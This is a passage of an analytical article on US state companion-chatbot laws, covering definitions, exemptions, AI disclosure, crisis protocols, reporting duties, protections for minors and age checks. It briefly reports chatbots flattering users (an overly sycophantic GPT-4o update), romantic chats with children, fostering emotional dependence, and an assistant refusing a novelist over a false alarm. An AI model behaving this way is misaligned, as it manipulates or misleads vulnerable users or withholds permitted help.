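Colorado's act also shows that a law's title and reach can differ in either direction. Its title refers to a "conversational artificial intelligence service" and doesn't include the word "companion", but many people discuss it as a companion law, and it appears on both lists of companion chatbot statutes.

According to Tobey and colleagues' summary, Hawaii, Georgia and Rhode Island are in the larger group of states whose laws apply to bots that exhibit anthropomorphic features and sustain relationships across several interactions. The summary doesn't distinguish between bots that can sustain a relationship, bots that do, and bots designed to. The study assistant would meet a test based on ability and, with this user, probably one based on behaviour too. A design requirement like Oregon's could exclude it.

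Hawaii's law is the only one of the twelve without an exception for business uses. A product that meets its definition isn't exempt just because it was sold for work. The law would also cover a company's customer-service bot if the bot was human-like enough and remembered customers well enough to sustain something like a relationship.

New York may soon have the widest definition of all. The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), bill S9051-B, defines a "covered AI companion" as any generative AI system with a natural-language interface that provides "ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs". Generative AI produces new text, images or sound, so the term includes every chatbot that runs on a language model, whether or not it is designed as a companion.

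The Senate's printed text predates the final vote, so it doesn't show whether the bill became law, and Tobey and colleagues listed only Article 47 for New York in September. If enacted, the bill would take effect on 1 January 2027. Its definition of a "covered AI companion" is very wide, but its prohibition applies to certain features, such as claims to have human emotions. An operator could not provide those features unless it had determined that the user was not a minor. An assistant could therefore be a "covered AI companion" for everyone while the prohibition affected only some of its users.

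### The exceptions, and the words that decide them

An assistant that meets a law's definition may still be exempt, because nearly all the laws exclude some products. In California and Washington, the two states whose definitions most clearly cover assistants, the exceptions are for bots with a narrow job, so they don't apply to an assistant that will discuss anything. MultiState's survey says that most of the laws exempt systems whose primary purpose is not companionship, which would largely exclude general-purpose assistants, but that description is wrong for these two states.

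California's exception covers a bot that is "used only for" customer service, a business's operations, productivity and analysis related to source information, internal research or technical assistance. Help with coding is probably technical assistance. Help with studying is more doubtful, since education isn't on the list, though summarising a textbook chapter might count as analysis of source information. Talking about a breakup isn't covered. The exception depends on how the bot is used, so the company's advertising doesn't help it qualify.

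Taken literally, this means that a single user could bring a product under the law. An operator would object that a customer who confides in an airline's refund bot shouldn't turn the airline into the operator of a companion chatbot, and that "used" must refer to the uses for which the company provides the bot. That argument is decent for the airline, which expects questions about refunds, but much weaker for a general-purpose assistant. OpenAI publishes figures on how many ChatGPT messages concern relationships and personal reflection, so it could hardly argue that people use ChatGPT only for work.

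Washington's exemption for business bots also has the words "used only for", but a bot loses the exemption if it both sustains a relationship over several interactions and generates outputs likely to elicit an emotional response. The study assistant does both, at least with this user. A separate exception covers educational tools, but only those that are narrowly tailored, serve only specific curriculum goals, are used in schools or other instructional settings, and provide no open-ended companionship. A study assistant sold to the public would have trouble with nearly every one of these conditions. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the law may still cover even some tutoring systems.

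New York's Article 47 has a far broader exemption, which covers a system "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency improvements, or for research or technical assistance. Because of the word "primarily", an exempt system can have other uses, and the company controls both the design and the marketing. A user who talks about a breakup every night doesn't change what the company designed the assistant for or how it advertised it. This is the main reason the example probably falls outside Article 47, even if the assistant asks unprompted emotional questions.

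The exception fits less clearly for a product like ChatGPT, which OpenAI markets for almost every use. "Efficiency improvements" might describe many of those uses, but a company's marketing can also count against it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has compared ChatGPT to the AI in the film *Her* and announced that it can "act like a friend". A New York court deciding how OpenAI markets ChatGPT might well consider those statements.

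Oregon exempts software that "operates solely for the purpose of" any of a long list of activities, including education, productivity, information analysis and technical assistance. The exemption applies regardless of the software's ability to handle natural language. Both uses for which the company markets its assistant are on the list, but it is less clear that the assistant operates "solely" for them. If its purpose is whatever the company had in mind, it may qualify. But if the company knows that the assistant discusses heartbreak and lets it continue, it is hard to argue that education and coding are its sole purposes. Given this and the doubts about "designed", a ruling either way would not surprise me, but the design requirement makes coverage less likely in Oregon than in California or Washington.

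S9051-B has the strictest exception. It applies where an operator offers a system solely for efficiency, research or technical assistance, "provided that" the system is "unable to respond on topics outside of the specified purpose". The study assistant would lose this exemption the first time it answered a question about the breakup. To keep it, an operator would have to build a product that could talk only about, for example, code. A model that usually declines personal questions might not qualify, since a determined user can often persuade it to answer. The bill has a similar condition for customer-service bots but none for systems that a business uses internally.

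S9051-B also uses the definition of an AI companion from Article 47, New York's 2025 law, but omits that law's exceptions. An assistant could therefore be exempt from the 2025 law because of how it is marketed, yet be covered by S9051-B because it can discuss any topic.

California, Oregon and Washington already base an exemption on what a product can't do. Their laws exempt a video game character only if it sticks to the game and can't discuss subjects such as mental health or self-harm. S9051-B would extend this approach to office software.

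California, Washington and Oregon each have an exemption for stand-alone smart speakers that does not cover phone apps. In California and Washington, it applies only if the speaker neither sustains a relationship nor produces outputs likely to elicit emotional responses. Oregon has no such condition. If the company put its study assistant into a kitchen speaker, Oregon's law would clearly not apply, but the other two still would. Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists "general virtual assistants" among Washington's exclusions. This could mislead the maker of an ordinary chatbot app, because the statute exempts only the stand-alone device.

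Some exclusions depend on who provides the assistant or on whether the use is personal, but none of them exempts a company that sells its assistant to the public. Article 47 and Washington's law both define a user as someone who uses the chatbot for personal use, so an employee who asks a company assistant about a spreadsheet is not a user. The version of SB 1119 that the committee analysed in July excluded employers that offer a chatbot exclusively to employees for work, and colleges that offer one exclusively for educational settings.

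### Who could settle the scope

ZwillGen and the Future of Privacy Forum base their readings on the text of the laws, and neither cites a court or regulator deciding whether a general-purpose assistant is covered. The "yes" for California and Washington is therefore an interpretation, though a strong one. California's SB 243 lets an injured person sue, so a judge could have to decide the question once someone sues an assistant's maker and the company argues that its product isn't a companion chatbot.

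Colorado may be the first state where a regulator officially answers this question. The Colorado Attorney General's Office (2026) filed draft rules on 11 August to clarify and implement the chatbot act, and the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) set a public hearing to begin on 26 October. In its comments, NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, asked for rules making clear that a service which "primarily simulates human conversation" does not include general-purpose productivity tools, arguing that the act's core concern is companion-style services. NetChoice has an interest in a narrow reading, but its request suggests that it didn't think the act's text was clear enough.

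The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment* (2026) proposed to address part of this problem by exempting a feature inside another program if the feature wasn't designed to simulate emotional companionship or encourage emotional dependence. But the feature also had to be something other than a "conversational artificial intelligence service", the term the act defines. A chatbot built into a word processor would qualify only if it already fell outside the main definition, so the dispute would still be about the meaning of "primarily". If the state's final rules adopt NetChoice's reading of that word, Colorado's law will cover fewer assistants than California's, even though Colorado's definition doesn't require a relationship.

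## What do the state laws require for users of every age?

A company whose assistant falls under one of these laws owes adults much less than it owes children. The laws in California, Hawaii, New York, Oregon and Washington don't directly stop an assistant from calling an adult user "wife" or pleading with one who wants to log off. The company must tell at least some users that the assistant is an AI, and must respond to talk of suicide. All of these states except New York also require regular reports, and a few states restrict claims of professional expertise.

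An opening notice, a published protocol and a count of referrals would be small burdens for a general-purpose assistant. Checking every conversation for signs of suicidal thinking would affect ordinary use, as would Washington's requirement to keep the assistant from claiming to be human. A California rule that takes effect in July 2027 would also affect ordinary use. Under SB 1119 (final text reproduced by the bill-tracking site GovBuddy), an operator that doesn't determine its users' ages must give everyone the protections meant for children, including a one-hour limit on sessions.

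Hawaii's law probably covers fewer assistants than Tobey and colleagues' summary suggests. Much like New York's law, the Hawaii State Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Disclosure and Safety Act* (2026) defines a companion as a system designed to simulate a relationship through three listed behaviours.

### Telling users that they are talking to an AI

California, Hawaii and Oregon require a notice to adults only if a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human. Someone who opens ChatGPT and types a question probably wouldn't, so the makers of most text assistants could argue that they owe adults no notice. That argument is weaker for assistants with a realistic voice. *New California 'Companion Chatbot' Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (Levi, McTigue and Slawe) notes that California's law doesn't explain how to apply the test, and suggests that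 companies consider giving the notice anyway because of the risk of lawsuits.

New York and Washington require the notice whether or not anyone would be misled. The New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025) requires a notice at the start of an interaction, which need not appear more than once a day, and another at least every three hours while the interaction continues. Washington has the same three-hour interval but no once-a-day limit, so someone who opens the assistant ten times a day might get ten notices.

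Washington's act also doesn't define "continued interaction", so it is unclear whether a user who asks one question at noon and another at half past three is due a reminder. Colorado is trying to settle this for its own law. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) treats an interaction as continuous if it "regularly persists regardless of temporary pauses", even across several threads. Under the draft, a day of scattered questions could count as one continuous interaction.

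Legislators in two other states considered repeated reminders for adults and dropped them. In California, amendments limited the three-hour reminders to users the operator knows to be minors, according to an analysis from the state legislature. A conference committee of the Hawaii State Legislature (2026) replaced three-hour reminders for all users with hourly ones for minors.

Washington's other rule, which could matter more in daily use, requires an operator to take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from claiming to be human, including when a user asks, and from producing any output that "refutes or conflicts with" the notice. Several states have a similar rule for minors, but Tobey and colleagues single out Washington for applying it to users of every age.

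For someone with an AI husband, this means getting an honest answer to "are you real?" The implications for fiction are less clear. Suppose a user asks an assistant to play a hiring manager in a mock interview, then asks how long the manager has worked there. If the assistant says "eleven years", its answer conflicts with the notice under a literal reading of the act. A court would probably see no deception, since the user set up the scene, and the act demands only reasonable measures. But the act has no exception for role-play, so a cautious company might make its assistant break character more often than users would like.

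### Do repeated reminders help?

Supporters of reminders want more of them than most states require. An opinion piece in Undark (2025) calls for frequent reminders during emotionally sensitive conversations, whether or not the company presents the chatbot as a therapist. Data & Society's *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms* also recommends regular reminders instead of one-time notices. Both are policy proposals and report no experiments on reminders.

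The main case against reminding users that they're talking to a chatbot comes from Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media at Michigan State University. They published a commentary in the journal *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in early 2026. Their concerns include New York's three-hour rule, according to The State News (2026). Laestadius told The Independent that current evidence doesn't support the idea that these reminders would make people less attached. Campos-Castillo added that people often confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge or tease them.

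If that is right, a reminder could encourage the intimacy it is supposed to limit. WUWM (2026) also reports a concern that people may then disclose things without the legal protection they would have with a doctor or lawyer.

Reminders that a chatbot isn't human may also harm users. The University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* describes research on people who get support from a chatbot and are saddened by knowing that it isn't human. The researchers fear that, in the most extreme cases, a reminder could lead someone to think of suicide as a way to join the chatbot. Campos-Castillo said that a young person who died by suicide had expressed a wish to join the chatbot in a final message.

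The commentary is based on earlier research, not a trial of reminders. One final message shows that the wish exists, but not that a reminder would cause or strengthen it. The researchers suggest that a reminder could worsen a lonely user's distress but might do less harm in a calmer conversation, according to a release from the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee. MSUToday (2026) reports that they want studies of how reminders affect emotional dependence and how best to word them. A useful trial would randomly assign people who already have AI companions to receive reminders or not, then track their attachment and mood for several weeks.

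Reminding these users that they are talking to an AI seems to address the smaller problem. In the posts from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, emotional dependence appeared about twice as often as confusion about what was real, and the forum's name suggests that most members already know they are talking to an AI.

A three-hour reminder would also rarely appear. Even the heaviest user in the month-long ChatGPT trial averaged less than half an hour a day, so most users of a general-purpose assistant would see only the opening notice. The later reminders would go to people who talk for hours. These people are probably more attached to the assistant than most, and may be the ones the reminders upset.

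### How a crisis protocol works

All twelve companion laws require a *crisis protocol*, a procedure for detecting talk of suicide or self-harm and referring the user to help. For example, someone who uses an assistant for coding and has been telling it about a breakup might write one night that there is no point in going on. Tobey and colleagues note that most states make the protocol a condition of offering the chatbot.

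The system first has to recognise when a user expresses thoughts of suicide or self-harm. ZwillGen thinks California's law may require operators to monitor both prompts and replies in real time. A general-purpose assistant would then have to check requests for recipes and code as well, because any conversation could turn to self-harm. Washington's law requires "reasonable methods" of detection and includes eating disorders.

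Hawaii's law goes further and requires "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal ideation and the risk of self-harm. Tobey and colleagues describe it as the only law besides Oregon's that refers even indirectly to clinical practice, but California's SB 243 also requires evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation.

Under the definition in Colorado's August draft, researchers must have validated the method and tested it for reliability, validity, sensitivity (how many real cases it catches) and specificity (how well it avoids false alarms). The draft's examples include the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale and the ninth question of the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire. An assistant could ask users these questions, which would turn the chat into a screening interview. The company could instead train software to infer the risk from ordinary messages, but it would then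 need separate evidence that the software works.

False alarms are a bigger problem for an assistant that people use for everything. If 1,000 of a million conversations involved real suicidal thinking, a detector that caught 95% of those but wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would raise 950 correct alerts and 9,990 false ones. About nine in ten alerts would therefore concern someone like a novelist or a nursing student. These figures are invented, but the problem arises whenever real cases are rare. A false alarm is a minor nuisance if the assistant only adds a hotline number below its answer, but it does more harm if the assistant refuses to help with the novel.

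The assistant must then direct the user to help. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701* lists the 988 crisis line as one option. Oregon is stricter and requires the assistant to provide contact details and a link for 988, though it may instead offer a youth line if the operator identifies the user as under 25. The protocol must also keep the chatbot from encouraging suicide or self-harm. Washington also requires operators to take reasonable measures against content "describing how to commit self-harm," which could affect some answers about drug doses or poisons.

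Some chatbots seem to miss this step often. Healthier Colorado (2026), an advocacy group that backed the state's law, cites a national study in *JAMA Network Open* in which more than 40% of young people who had sought mental health advice from generative AI were never directed to professional help or crisis resources. Many of them may not have needed a crisis line, so the figure doesn't measure failures in emergencies.

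Oregon's act requires operators to plan for users who keep talking about wanting to die after seeing a hotline number. The operator must use "clinical best practices and expertise" to establish how the chatbot will provide "additional intervention". The act doesn't define that intervention or require a human to take over. The assistant could ask whether the user is in immediate danger, or offer to help contact a friend. Data & Society favours clinically tested "downshifts", which make the conversation less intense, and clear transitions to human support. An operator could include either in its Oregon protocol.

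Colorado and Georgia also require escalation when signs of crisis are repeated or severe. Colorado's August draft covers signs that "recur throughout a user's interactions". To detect them, the company may have to keep a record of suicidal remarks across sessions, perhaps even for users who have turned memory off. Keeping that record is intrusive, but the Raine family's complaint describes a decline over months, and a system that judged each message alone could miss a similar decline.

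Hawaii also requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from giving the impression that it is human while a user is seeking or receiving crisis help. For adults, this is a narrower version of Washington's rule, limited to conversations where a mistake could be most dangerous.

### What companies must report

From July 2027, operators in California must report each year how many crisis referrals they issued and what protocols they have. The reports go to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which publishes the data. Hawaii will require similar reports to its health department from 2028. In Oregon and Washington, operators must publish the count and the protocol themselves.

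The count is easy to produce but hard to interpret, because a high number could mean good detection, many distressed users or many false alarms. An assistant with hundreds of millions of users will have a high count in any case. California and Hawaii make the count harder to interpret by allowing only the listed information in the report, which doesn't include the number of users. California's legislators originally planned outside audits but replaced them with self-reporting.

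Colorado can require companies to report additional measures of how well their safeguards work, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. If the state required figures on missed cases and false alarms, companies would have to test their detectors.

### Posing as a professional

Hawaii bars operators from causing or programming a companion chatbot to indicate that it is designed to provide professional mental or behavioural health care. Colorado's rule covers more professions. Operators there may not represent a chatbot's output as equivalent to the work of licensed professionals in health care, law, mental health or dietetics, according to a fiscal note from the Colorado General Assembly.

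Some states have separate laws on AI that poses as a health professional. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) describes a Tennessee statute against AI systems that present themselves as licensed mental health professionals, and JD Supra's *Oregon Legislature Passes Bill Regulating Consumer-Facing Interactive AI* mentions an Oregon law aimed at AI that poses as a nurse. An earlier draft of Washington's act, the Washington State Legislature's *SHB 2225*, required a notice that the chatbot isn't a health care professional whenever someone sought medical advice, but the final act leaves it out.

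The limits in the companion laws would change a general-purpose assistant very little. It could still explain a blood test or a lease, because Hawaii and Colorado restrict only what the company claims about the advice. Advertising is riskier, since a slogan like "a lawyer in your pocket" might count as claiming that the assistant is equivalent to a lawyer.

### Who can sue, and for how much

| State | Who can sue under the companion law | What they can seek |
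|---|---|---|
| California | People injured by a violation | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater; an injunction; legal fees |
| Oregon | People injured by a violation | The same |
| Washington | The attorney general, and consumers through the state's Consumer Protection Act | For consumers: actual damages, an injunction, legal fees |
| New York | The attorney general | Up to $15,000 a day; an injunction |

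The entry for consumers in Washington is based on Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). Hawaii treats violations as unfair or deceptive practices but does not allow private lawsuits.

New York's penalties go to a suicide prevention fund (New York State Senate, *Enforcement*, 2025). A company fined at the maximum rate for a full year would owe about $5.5 million, which could put a small companion app out of business but would be a minor expense for OpenAI.

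Private suits are a greater threat to large companies, and Orrick warns of class actions. Neither California nor Oregon defines what counts as a single violation, so if an assistant failed ten times to refer the same user to a crisis line, the minimum damages could be $1,000 or $10,000. In a case about a death, actual damages would probably be far higher than either. But the person suing must show an injury caused by the violation, and someone who merely wasn't shown a notice would struggle to do that.

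Colorado may enforce its law lightly at first. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, a filing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) quotes the state as planning to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. The Chamber objects that this promise is not binding and wants at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations under them. The rules were still in draft in late October, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

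## What changes when the user is, or may be, a minor?

In the autumn of 2026, California and New York enacted laws that restrict how a chatbot may talk to children. These restrictions go well beyond what any state requires for adults. Both laws also protect users whose age the company hasn't checked, so an adult who never proves their age may get the children's version of an assistant.

California's law is SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, and New York's is S9051-B. According to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed S9051-B on 28 October, so its very wide definition of a chatbot applies from 1 January 2027.

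### The trouble with waiting until a company knows

*Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) points out that many state chatbot laws give minors extra protection only if the operator knows or should know their age. A narrower standard, *actual knowledge*, applies only when the operator does know. Under California's SB 243, which used this standard, an operator that knew a user was a minor had to say that the chatbot was an AI, suggest a break every three hours and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content.

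Under this standard, a 15-year-old who enters a false birth year gets the adult product, and a company that never asks about age has fewer duties than one that does. It is also unclear whether a company "knows" a user is a minor when the user mentions a tenth-grade chemistry test and only software reads the message. This problem comes up constantly with general-purpose assistants, because homework is one of their main uses and suggests a user's age without proving it.

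SB 1119 drops the standard by deleting the duties in SB 243 that depended on knowing that the user is a minor, according to the official digest on CalMatters. The timing looks like a mistake, because the deletion takes effect on 1 January 2027 but most of the new protections start on 1 July. On a plain reading, California will have neither the old break reminders nor the new time limits for those six months, although the crisis protocol for users of every age remains in force.

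### California: check ages or protect everyone

Under SB 1119, an operator can either determine each user's age or give every user the protections meant for children. An operator that chooses the second option may loosen the default settings only for users it actually knows to be adults. This reverses the old standard, under which not knowing a user's age meant less protection.

The default settings would make it hard for the operator of a general-purpose assistant to avoid checking ages. The operator must turn off push notifications and memory of past conversations, end each continuous session after an hour, and limit the child to two hours a day across all of the operator's chatbots. Few people would notice the time limits, since even the heaviest user in the month-long ChatGPT trial stayed well below them on average. But a freelance programmer who works with an assistant all afternoon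 on a personal account would reach them every day and have to prove their age to continue.

Only a parent can change these settings for a child, and only through a linked account, so a 17-year-old whose parents never link one keeps the two-hour limit. The memory rule is looser for 16- and 17-year-olds. The operator can let them reopen old conversations if it doesn't use those conversations to build a lasting profile. It can also leave memory on by default if it has effective controls to stop memory from weakening its safety measures. Jain and Park found that stored profiles make models more agreeable, which is some reason to treat memory as a risk.

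The operator must also take reasonable measures to prevent fourteen kinds of behaviour towards a child. Many concern the chatbot's relationship with the child: it should not claim to have emotions, express romantic interest, claim a special understanding of the child, encourage the child to rely on it for emotional support, discourage breaks or give "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context". Romantic behaviour by chatbots was a concern well before this bill. Tech.co's *Landmark California Bill Is First in Nation to Regulate AI Chatbots* mentions internal Meta documents that reportedly depicted the company's chatbot having "romantic" and "sensual" chats with children.

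SB 1119 goes further than the ordinary crisis protocol in emergencies. If an operator determines that a child is about to attempt suicide or self-harm, it must alert a linked parent or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line such as 988. It must then keep the relevant conversations for at least three years. These records would be central evidence in a lawsuit like the Raines'.

Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, the operator must also assess the risks it poses to children, document how it reduced those risks and publish a child safety policy. The assessment must cover physical, financial and severe psychological harm, intrusions on privacy and unlawful discrimination. Makers of general-purpose assistants release new versions often, and a "substantial modification" is any update that materially changes a chatbot's functionality or performance. The April 2025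 update that made GPT-4o overly flattering would probably have counted.

Independent audits begin by 1 January 2029 and recur every two years. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. The exemption probably covers most specialist companion apps and none of the makers of the leading assistants, so for the first three years the companion chatbot law would mainly require audits of companies that make general-purpose assistants.

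Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. A child who suffers actual harm, or a parent on the child's behalf, can also sue for damages. Unlike SB 243, the new law sets no minimum award, and a claim for emotional harm requires serious emotional distress.

A company that shuts out minors would avoid most of these duties, though it would still have to determine users' ages and publish a description of how it does so. That might be a sensible trade for a companion app, but the company behind an assistant that students use every day would give up a large group of users, and those students would lose a useful tool.

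### New York: twelve features and few excuses

*A Victory for Children*, a California State Senate press release from the legislators who wrote SB 1119, describes California's protections as the most comprehensive in the country, while ABC News quotes Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media calling New York's law "the strongest kids' AI safety bill". California's law has more parts, but New York's, though shorter, is harder to comply with.

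The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) allows an operator to provide any of twelve "unsafe" features to a user in the state only if the operator doesn't know the user to be a minor and has used a permitted method to determine that the user isn't one. The law therefore also applies to every adult whose age the operator hasn't determined, although news reports tend to describe it as a ban on certain behaviour towards children.

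The table lists the twelve features and shows how they apply to a single message. Suppose a 14-year-old asks an assistant for help with fractions, and the assistant's reply begins, "Great question! Did the test you were worried about yesterday go well?"

| Clause | What the chatbot must not do | Does the message breach it? |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Suggest that it is human, alive or feels human emotions | No |
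| (b) | State or imply a personal or professional relationship with the user, or a role as an authority figure | Arguably |
| (c) | Present output as its personal opinion or as an emotional appeal | Arguably |
| (d) | Engage in flattery or sycophancy | Arguably |
| (e) | Raise the user's emotions unprompted, beyond a direct response | Probably |
| (f) | Use personal or health matters from an earlier session, or from more than twelve hours before | Almost certainly |
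| (g) | Deceive minors about its mechanical and non-sentient nature | No |
| (h) | Simulate companionship, or deceive minors, in other ways that the attorney general lists in regulations | Depends on the regulations |
| (i) | Promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse | No |
| (j) | Encourage secrecy, isolation or avoiding help from professionals and suitable adults | No |
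| (k) | Put engagement ahead of its own safety guardrails | No |
| (l) | Produce or facilitate sexually explicit material | No |

Clause (f) is the clearest problem. A worry about a test is a matter personal to the user, and the assistant learned of it the day before. Even if only ten hours passed, from ten at night to eight in the morning, the clause also bars anything from "any previous user session". The law doesn't define a session, and the company's best argument would be that it was all one session because the student never closed the chat.

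Clause (e) bars unprompted questions based on emotion and unprompted "content regarding the user's emotions". The words "you were worried about" in the message weaken the argument a company could make that asking how a test went is a question about a result rather than an emotion. If the student had opened with "I got my test back", the question would be a direct response and clause (e) wouldn't apply, though clause (f) still might.

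"Great question!" is harder to judge. It is flattery because the assistant would say it about almost any question, but a patient teacher might say it too. The law defines neither flattery nor sycophancy. It also lacks California's words "excessive" and "disproportionate", so an attorney general wouldn't need to show that the praise went too far. "Great question!" could also count as a personal opinion under clause (c).

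Under clause (b), remembering someone's worries and asking after them arguably implies a personal relationship, though that argument is weak when it rests on a single message. The clause has a wider effect on education because it also covers professional relationships and the role of an authority figure. An assistant that told a child "I'm your maths tutor" would probably breach it.

In California the same message would probably be lawful. Memory would be off by default for a 14-year-old, but a parent could turn it on, and two words of praise are unlikely to count as excessive. New York's law does not let parents override its restrictions.

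The student would lose very little without the message, because the assistant could still explain the fractions. Other effects of clause (f) are more troubling. If a student mentioned having dyslexia last week, the assistant could not use that to adjust today's explanation. Read literally, the clause also stops it from using last week's remarks about suicide to recognise that a child is getting worse. Colorado and Georgia require operators to respond to repeated signs of crisis, and California excludes information needed for a child's safety from its definition of memory. New York's clause has no such exception. An attorney general would be very unlikely to sue a company for noticing that a child was in danger, but the company's lawyers may not want to rely on that.

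New York's law is also strict about mistakes. California's law requires "reasonable measures", so a single lapse by a company that tests its model carefully isn't necessarily a violation. New York prohibits features that produce the listed outputs "at any point" in an interaction. Because a language model's replies vary between conversations, no developer can guarantee that its model will never flatter anyone. One could argue that the New York law targets "design features", so a stray compliment violates it only if it results from how the company built the product. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press, in the story ABC News carried, that the law raises questions about "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

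The law itself authorizes only the attorney general to enforce it. The remedies include an injunction, repayment of money or profits, damages and civil penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. A court can also order a company to destroy data it obtained unlawfully and any algorithm trained on that data. Losing a model would cost the maker of a general-purpose assistant far more than most fines. A court might hesitate to order a model destroyed over a few chats in an enormous training set, but even a small risk gives the company a reason to keep minors' conversations out of training.

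### How a company finds out someone's age

*Age assurance* means any method of establishing a user's age or age range. California relies first on a signal from the user's device. Eichen and Leong explain that the state's Digital Age Assurance Act requires operating systems to collect an age when someone sets up an account. When the user downloads and opens an app, the developer must ask for the user's age bracket. Minors fall into three brackets, divided at the 13th and 16th birthdays, and all adults share a fourth. The law then treats the developer as having actual knowledge of the user's bracket.

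The signal is inexpensive and reveals little, since the developer learns only the user's age bracket, not their birthday. But it will be wrong if whoever set up the phone entered the wrong age, and a child who borrows a parent's tablet may be identified as an adult. There may be no signal when someone opens the assistant in a web browser. In that case, California applies a stricter standard from its social media law, under which the company must have "reasonably determined that the user is not a minor". In May, the state attorney general proposed regulations that would accept facial analysis, government identification and some cryptographic proofs, but not a user's own statement of their age.

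Facial age estimation software compares a photo or short video with patterns it has learned from faces of known age. It can't reliably distinguish someone who is nearly 18 from someone who has just turned 18. A company that wants to let few minors through can set the pass mark at, say, 22, but then it must send every adult who looks younger than that to another check. Comparing an identity document with a live photo is more precise, but it reveals the person's name and date of birth to whoever does the checking and excludes adults who have no suitable document.

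Cryptographic proofs are the most promising option for privacy. Once a trusted body has verified someone's age, a zero-knowledge proof lets that person prove they are over 18 without revealing anything else about themselves. The method still depends on that first verification and on enough people having a usable credential.

Even a fairly accurate age check would mistake many adults for minors, because most users are adults. Suppose an assistant has ten million users, one million of them minors, and its check is wrong 5% of the time in each direction. It would treat 50,000 minors as adults and 450,000 adults as minors. Those adults would have to hand over more information or put up with the children's version. Many people like chatbots partly because no one else knows what they have said, so an identity check may put off the adults who use one to talk about an illness or a marriage.

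New York's law tries to limit these drawbacks by requiring companies to offer more than one verification method and let users choose. This is less demanding than the rule LaCasse describes in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, which is that providers must use multiple methods to verify users. At least one of the methods offered must either avoid government identification or keep the user anonymous to the operator. The company must delete the information immediately after the check unless another law requires keeping it.

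These rules apply until the state issues its own regulations on methods, and they allow a company to accept a user's word only when the user says they are a minor. California's device signal could therefore be inadequate in New York if it only passes on an age that the user typed in, since that looks a lot like self-declaration. A company that operates in both states might need a second age check for its New York users.

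### Colorado's draft rules

Colorado's chatbot act takes a middle course by requiring operators to estimate users' ages but letting them use any commercially reasonable or generally accepted method. Governor Jared Polis signed it on 29 May, according to the Colorado Department of Law (2026). The act doesn't require the state to write rules, but the Colorado Attorney General chose to do so to make companies' obligations clearer.

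The rules are not final. The state revised its August draft on 6 October, before the public hearing later that month. Crenshaw said the revised draft made some constructive changes. The privacy group EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay urged the state to strengthen the rules.

The Colorado Department of Law's August draft (2026) would bar companies from relying solely on what users say about their age, or from making identity documents the only way to verify it. A company could not treat someone as an adult on the basis of an inconclusive check. It would also have to revisit its age estimate as new evidence appeared, including from conversations. The draft's examples are recurring talk of high school and users who consistently describe interactions with a parent from the child's position.

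This would catch some teenagers who lied about their birth year, but it would also require software to search private conversations for clues about the user's age. Those clues could make adults look like minors, because teachers discuss high school when planning lessons and many adults talk about their parents. The draft doesn't specify how much such evidence is needed to override an earlier finding that the user is an adult.

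For minors, the draft would turn memory off by default and keep their data out of training. Unlike California, it would let minors, not only their parents, change these settings. That respects a 17-year-old's wish to manage their own account, but it gives little protection to a teenager who is already attached to the chatbot and wants it to remember everything.

The act also requires reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from simulating emotional dependence or isolating a minor from people who could help. To judge those measures, the state would consider whether the company had tested its safeguards in realistic scenarios. In the draft's examples, a chatbot implies that only it understands the child, asks the child to keep their chats secret, or uses guilt or loneliness to keep the child talking. An assistant could ask how a test went without doing any of these, so Colorado's approach suits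 ordinary tutoring better than New York's.

Some of the draft would still affect plain study tools. The act prohibits giving minors rewards at unpredictable intervals to increase engagement, and the draft's examples of rewards include badges and login streaks. Minors would also see a permanent notice that the chatbot is an AI, in type at least as large as the largest text on the screen. On a phone, the notice could take up much of the display.

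### What companies have done, and whether it works

Companies began to separate teenagers from adults before these laws required it. In September 2025, a month after the Raines sued, OpenAI added parental controls to ChatGPT. Once a parent and a teenager link their accounts, the parent can set quiet hours and switch off features such as memory and voice. OpenAI may also alert the parent if it detects signs of acute distress. In January 2026, OpenAI began to roll out age prediction, which uses signals such as the user's stated age, the age of the account and the times of day it is active. Accounts that seem to belong to minors get a more restricted ChatGPT, and adults misclassified as minors can confirm their age with a selfie.

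Character.AI took a blunter approach. In November 2025 it stopped letting users under 18 hold open-ended conversations with its characters.

There is little public evidence on how well these measures work. Parental controls help only when a parent knows about them and the teenager agrees to link accounts, and a teenager can get around them by opening a second account. The families least likely to set them up may include those where a child most needs help. SB 1119 partly addresses this by making the restrictive settings the default, so they apply even if parents do nothing. But those settings depend on the company correctly identifying the user as a minor.

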